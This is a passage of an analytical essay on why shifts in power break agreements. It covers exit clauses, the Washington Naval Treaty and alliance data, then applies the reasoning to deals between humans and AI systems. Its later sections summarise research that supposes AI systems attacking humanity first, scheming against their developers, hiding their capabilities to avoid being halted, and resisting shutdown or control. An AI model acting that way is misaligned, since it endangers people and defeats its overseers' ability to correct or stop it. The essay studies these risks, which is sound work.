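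An exit clause can also matter when no one leaves permanently. The United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to press their members for changes, and later rejoined both. In the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities left the old world trade agreement and joined its replacement, so developing countries had to accept a package that favoured American and European interests. Every party has the same formal right to leave, but that right gives more leverage to the party whose departure would hurt the others most.

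### Promising less

A government can also protect itself by narrowing what it promises. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, argue that democratic leaders do this because they expect voters to punish a broken promise. They examined 536 alliances signed between 1815 and 2003. With other factors at their average values, the chance that an alliance promised only consultation was 20% if no member was a democracy, 35% if half were, and 55% if all were. Defence pacts in which more members were democracies were also more likely to limit the duty to fight, for example to a named enemy or region.

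The 1912 agreement between Britain and France is a good example of a cautious promise. Their military staffs had been planning together, and the two governments agreed to discuss joint action if a crisis came. But the text made clear that neither had promised to fight. Britain went to war beside France in 1914, but staying out would not have broken the agreement.

Careful drafting can improve a state's record of keeping its promises without changing what the state does. Suppose a state's ally is attacked ten times, six of them by the same enemy, and the state is willing to fight only that enemy. If it promised to help against any attacker, it keeps its promise 60% of the time. If it promised to help only against that enemy, it keeps its promise every time, but the ally gets the same help.

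Chiba and colleagues conclude that the governments that would feel most bound by a promise are the most selective about making one, so they rarely end up wanting to break it. This makes it hard to measure what treaties achieve, because a researcher sees a state doing what it would have been happy to do without the promise. Their conclusion gives some support to the view that terms record existing commitment. But it also implies that the text matters to these governments, because they wouldn't take such care over promises they felt free to ignore.

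Narrow terms also have a drawback, because a promise to consult is less likely to deter an attacker than a promise to fight. And if power shifts so far that a government no longer wants even a narrow duty, careful drafting won't keep that government in the agreement.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The five leading naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan's limit was therefore three-fifths of the American or British limit.

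The negotiators allowed for change by letting a government call a conference if it thought new circumstances had affected its naval security. Any party could also end the treaty for all five, at the end of 1936 or later, by giving two years' notice.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would withdraw from the Washington Naval Treaty. It had seized Manchuria in 1931 and had announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. Naval officers who had always resented the treaty's lower limits for Japan had become the dominant faction in Tokyo. At a new conference in London, Japan's delegates demanded equal limits, and they walked out in January 1936 when the other powers refused.

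The limits lapsed on 31 December 1936, and Britain laid down two new battleships the next day. In November 1937, Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

Japan left lawfully, unlike Russia in the Black Sea case. The notice period gave the other powers two years to design ships and find money while Japan was still bound, which was useful because a large battleship could take four years to build. Nobody can know whether Japan would have broken a permanent treaty sooner.

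A renegotiation clause works only if there is still some bargain that all the parties prefer to no agreement. The conference gave the governments a place to renegotiate, but the clauses couldn't preserve the limits, because the British and American governments preferred no limits to equality with Japan, and Japan preferred no limits to the old ratio. In the coffee talks, Brazil preferred a smaller quota to no agreement, at least until the 1980s.

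The Washington treaty also had no inspectors. States have since relied more on outside monitoring. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, 63% of the disarmament agreements in her sample formally involve an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring. Such monitoring can expose secret cheating, but it would have made little difference to a government that announced its exit two years in advance.

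Japan's naval strength, leaders and aims had all changed since 1922, so the case can't show how the treaty would have fared if only the balance of power had changed.

### Terms after power has shifted

To find out whether terms help after a power shift, a researcher would have to compare treaties that had been through one and differed in their terms. Leeds and Savun did not do this. Their model multiplies the effect of a power shift by the effect of each term, and they did not test whether the terms work as well after a shift.

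On that assumption, non-military cooperation almost exactly offsets a power shift. If an alliance with neither has a 2% yearly risk of violation, a power shift alone would raise the risk to 5.1%, and non-military cooperation alone would lower it to about 0.8%. With both, the risk would be 1.9%.

The result for alliances with both a power shift and non-military cooperation comes from the form of the equation rather than from the data. An average reduction in risk of about 62% could combine a reduction of 80% where power hadn't changed with one of only 40% where it had. A researcher could test this by adding a term to the model that applies only to alliances with both, then checking whether their risk differs from what multiplying the two separate effects predicts. With only 105 violations, the estimate might be too imprecise to be useful.

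Koremenos's work on coffee comes closest to this question because it examines duration and renegotiation when bargaining power changes unpredictably. But it tests the idea in only one market, where the parties were dividing export earnings and had no need to fear attack. Chiba and colleagues, and Koremenos in her larger samples, explain which terms governments choose, but not how well those terms work after power shifts.

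The case for notice periods is fairly strong even without such a test, because they give the other side time to prepare without having to change what the stronger party wants. That time is more useful the longer the departing state needs to gain an advantage from leaving. Two years' notice was useful when a battleship took four years to build, but it would be less useful for a weapon that a state could produce in a month. Notice also protects nobody if the stronger state ignores the requirement, so it works best when withdrawing properly is only slightly slower than cheating.

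Linking an alliance to other benefits, such as trade, can do more to preserve it, because the link gives the stronger state a reason to stay. If the military side of the alliance has become a burden of 1 unit to that state, but trade with its partner is worth 2, it will keep the treaty as long as it must accept or reject both together. The link fails if the state can get the same trade elsewhere, or if its partner needs the trade too badly to cut it off. Either is more likely when the state has grown much stronger, so the link may protect the alliance least after the largest shifts.

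## What a fast power shift would mean for agreements between humans and AI systems

AI systems are growing more capable, and the companies that build them expect this to continue. If people made agreements with such systems, both sides would know from the start that the AI system was likely to become much stronger. Scholars can count how often alliances have been kept or broken, but no such record exists for agreements between humans and AI systems, so the debate relies on models and analogies.

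In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining theory of war to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do human work across much of the economy. He assumes that such systems have goals that conflict with human goals, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. To count as a party in this argument, an AI system has to pursue goals and adjust to what other parties do, but it doesn't have to be conscious.

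### Why growth blocks the bargain

Goldstein argues that continual growth in AI capabilities creates the same commitment problem that Fearon described between states. Humans are the declining side, so they may prefer to attack while they are stronger. AI systems can foresee that attack and may strike first.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI capabilities to grow. Performance improves predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. And AI systems may take over the work of improving AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next. He thinks sudden jumps may be among the most dangerous shifts, because bargaining can often adjust to gradual ones. A fast shift also leaves the declining side less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an agreement.

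His evidence for sudden jumps comes from benchmark tests, and he acknowledges that there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of military victory. A jump in test scores may therefore reflect a much smaller jump in bargaining power, or none.

Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power, such as one that gave AI systems a right to improve themselves or one that let humans switch them off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would shift power somewhat. That seems too pessimistic, because rivals in Fearon's later model can accept a long series of small shifts. A compromise that kept each improvement small might therefore hold.

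To deal with power shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. He also suggests measuring capabilities better, so that the two sides disagree less about who would win a conflict, and increasing trade, so that both would lose more by fighting. He says little about who would enforce a limit on capability growth.

One objection is that neither humanity nor AI systems form a single party. Goldstein replies that the argument requires only some AI system, or some group acting together, with enough power to compete with states. But he accepts that the model doesn't apply to systems vastly stronger than humans, which would not bargain with us, just as people don't bargain with ants. If growth is as fast as he fears, AI systems might be comparable to humanity in power for only a short time.

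### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a legal way to avoid conflict between humans and AI systems. In their basic model, each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

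A promise not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. A human promise never to shut AI systems down wouldn't help either. Humans would give up more by keeping it as the systems grew stronger, so the systems would have reason to doubt it from the start.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans could then make a series of small exchanges with them, such as computing power for a cancer treatment. In a simplified version of the model, each completed exchange is worth 4 points to each side, and destroying the other side is worth 10. Three exchanges are therefore worth 12 points to each side, more than destroying the other.

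The prize for destroying the other side stays at 10 throughout. If growing power raised it to 13 for the AI system by the third exchange, the system would do better to attack than to finish the series. Humans who expected this would have a reason to attack earlier, and the whole series could collapse.

In Powell's model, peace leaves more for the two sides to share than war does, yet a large enough shift in power still prevents a deal. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides better off, whereas a promise not to shut systems down only moves benefits from one side to the other. But gains from trade only raise the limit on how large a shift peace can survive.

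They accept that an AI system would have no reason to keep trading with humans if it could defeat them with little loss to itself and had no use for their work. But they expect a system to need extraordinary power before it reaches that point, because of comparative advantage. Even if it did every task better than people, it would gain by leaving the less valuable tasks to them and using its own limited time for the rest. The main exception is a shortage of something humans need to live, such as energy.

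They also oppose a right to self-improvement, since it could make humans' other promises less believable. They suggest forbidding AI systems from increasing their own capabilities without human oversight, and basing penalties on how much a breach would help a system escape control rather than on the harm done so far.

### When AI systems stop needing people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, replies that trade protects people only while they have leverage. In his model, an AI system that doesn't care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

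share of resources humans need < output the AI system would lose without human help + output humans could destroy

where both terms on the right are fractions of what the system could produce at full capacity. Suppose humans need 10% of all resources to be as well off as before. If the system would lose 30% of its output without them, it can afford to leave them that much. If it would lose only 4%, and humans could destroy another 3%, it won't.

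The second kind of leverage shrinks as the system grows. Damage equal to 3% of its output today would equal 0.3% of it once that output had grown tenfold. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and suggest that humans keep expanding their ability to impose losses, for example with an emergency mechanism that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips.

Comparative advantage is a weaker safeguard in Mohseni's model than it first seems. It means that human work adds something, but what it adds has to be worth more than the resources people need. Tractors and motor vehicles replaced most horses and mules in the United States, although the animals could presumably still have done some useful work.

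Mohseni assumes without proving that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable. Matthew Barnett, whose essay he answers, argues that a system that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that humans would keep what they have if the system could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. The two disagree mainly about whether such a system would keep wanting more land, energy and materials.

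### Deals with early systems

Some researchers propose making deals with AI systems before they become dangerous. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concerns systems that work against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Humans would compensate such a system for helping to make later ones safe. One author writes in a summary that systems strong enough to take over would probably refuse a deal. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains that a weaker system might accept because, without a deal, it has only the uncooperative option.

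Under these proposals, it is the humans' promise that has to last, because the AI system does its part early and humans do theirs later. The system therefore has to trust them, which is why Redwood Research calls credible commitments a fundamental challenge. By the time the humans' part is due, the system may be obsolete and unable to respond to a broken promise. Worse, its successors may control the resources that humans had promised it.

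In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) considers deals in which a system agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans would pay the system afterwards if they could verify that it had complied and that it would use the money acceptably. The system would have to trust people for longer than it had to behave well, because they would pay only after the term ended.

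*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organisation Forethought, aims to let AI systems trust a company when it makes an honest offer. That could help a system tell a sincere offer from a test, but a company could make a sincere offer and later change its mind. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* instead recommends deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, which would avoid long-term human promises.

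Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting also has a drawback, because some valuable deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. Its example is that nobody will insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened. By the same logic, two parties might agree to share gains while either could still turn out to be the weaker one. But the winner would have to share its gains after learning that it had won, when it would be most tempted to refuse.

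A stronger reply to Goldstein is that AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that states can't. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni models two AI systems that can make credible commitments before they bargain, while their capabilities change. Tools that inspect a system's inner workings could make such commitments possible by verifying what the system will do. If people could check an AI system this way, and the result still held after it became stronger, the commitment problem would largely disappear. But DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible, and his model has no human party. Mohseni points out that a constraint inside the system that still protects people once they have no leverage is a form of alignment, and such agreements were supposed to avoid the need to solve alignment.

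*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make commitments could also enable extortion and leave no way to reverse a decision in a crisis.

### Weeks against years

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length at which models succeed 80% of the time.

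Leeds and Savun count a 10% change in a state's capability share as a power shift. Anything that doubles every four months grows by 10% in about 17 days. The alliances in their study that a member broke had lasted 8.8 years on average. Something that kept doubling every four months would double about 26 times in that period, though no one should assume the trend will last nearly that long.

Comparing AI task length with states' capability shares shows only that one measurable aspect of AI has been changing in weeks by a proportion that usually takes a state years. Task length doesn't measure power. A system that can finish a two-hour programming job instead of a one-hour job doesn't have twice the money, weapons or chance of winning a conflict. Task length also isn't measured relative to rivals, whereas a capability share is a fraction of a world total.

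Newer figures don't show whether the pace has held. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a level the strongest models had already reached.

### What the earlier findings imply

The bargaining model applies most directly of the earlier results, because it concerns the balance between two parties, which need not be states. The inference here is that humanity's present strength makes peace harder to keep when a shift is foreseen, because a party that could already take nearly everything has little to gain from a generous first offer. If humans would win a conflict today with a probability of 95%, and the other values from the small model stay the same (a discount factor of 0.9 a year and a loss of 0.5 units from fighting), peace survives in the strict version only if their chance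 falls by no more than about 1.1 percentage points in the next year. The limit was 5 points when the chance was 60%.

Trade would let humans accept a larger fall in their chance of winning a conflict, about 3.3 points if peaceful cooperation made the first year's prize a fifth larger. The limit would rise further if humans could also count on later receiving everything saved by avoiding a conflict, but a much stronger party has little reason to keep such a promise. All these numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows how to estimate either side's chance of winning.

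The alliance finding is less relevant to this question because it links broken promises to changes in a state's share of world power, and an AI system has no such share. If the pattern carried over at all, it would be a reason for concern about the human side too, because Leeds found that a state's own gains made it less likely to keep its word. A company or government that grew much stronger by using AI might then become less reliable in its promises to AI systems. A change of leadership might have a similar effect, as changes of government do in the alliance data. Both inferences are speculative, and the 154% increase in risk for alliances can't be used to estimate the size of either effect.

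The law on changed circumstances would do little to help a party leave an agreement. If both sides expected AI capabilities to grow, neither could plausibly call that growth unforeseen under Article 62, which in any case governs treaties between states. Contract law would be more relevant, but Salib and Goldstein say that contracts between humans and AI systems are at best unenforceable today.

The evidence on treaty terms suggests caution about notice periods. If an AI system had to give notice before leaving an agreement, humans would have time to prepare, as Japan's naval rivals did after its notice, but the system would also keep growing during that time. Something that doubles every four months is 64 times as large after two years.

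### What could replace an even balance

Humans and AI systems could try to avoid promises about the future by exchanging everything at once, so that neither side has to trust the other afterward. This works for goods that the recipient can check on delivery. It fails for research on making later systems safe, whose flaws might take years to show, and for lasting restraint, which has to continue after the exchange. Transferring computing power or money could also speed up the power shift that made the parties distrust each other.

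Repeated renewal would let humans and AI systems adjust the terms of an agreement as power changed, but renewing more often doesn't raise the limit on how much power can shift in a year. In the example with a 95% chance of winning, the limit is about 1.1 points a year with annual deals and 1.05 with weekly ones, because a party can hand over only a week's worth of benefits in a week. Frequent renewal is still useful if it prevents one large jump in power between meetings. Once the AI system is much stronger, though, it will set the terms of each renewal.

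Mutual dependence fails when the stronger side no longer needs what the other supplies, and it can fail for many people before then. Mohseni shows that if several groups can supply the same thing, they underbid one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controlled the supply of chips might keep its leverage for a long time, but everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

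Verifiable limits on growth would address the power shift itself, but they require someone to detect growth beyond the limit. In Mohseni's model, a rule that halts any highly capable system gives every such system a reason to hide its ability, even one that shares human goals. He recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Inspectors could also monitor things that are harder to hide, such as large data centres, but this would miss gains from better software.

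A limit would also have to bind the people who build AI systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents running companies could commit not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others did the same. For now, humans run those companies, and several governments want the most capable systems for themselves. The limit would therefore largely be an agreement among companies and states, each of which might gain by breaking it first. The evidence from treaties applies more directly to that agreement than to any bargain with an AI system. The Washington naval limits lapsed when Japan wanted equality and the other powers refused, even though the ships were too large to hide.
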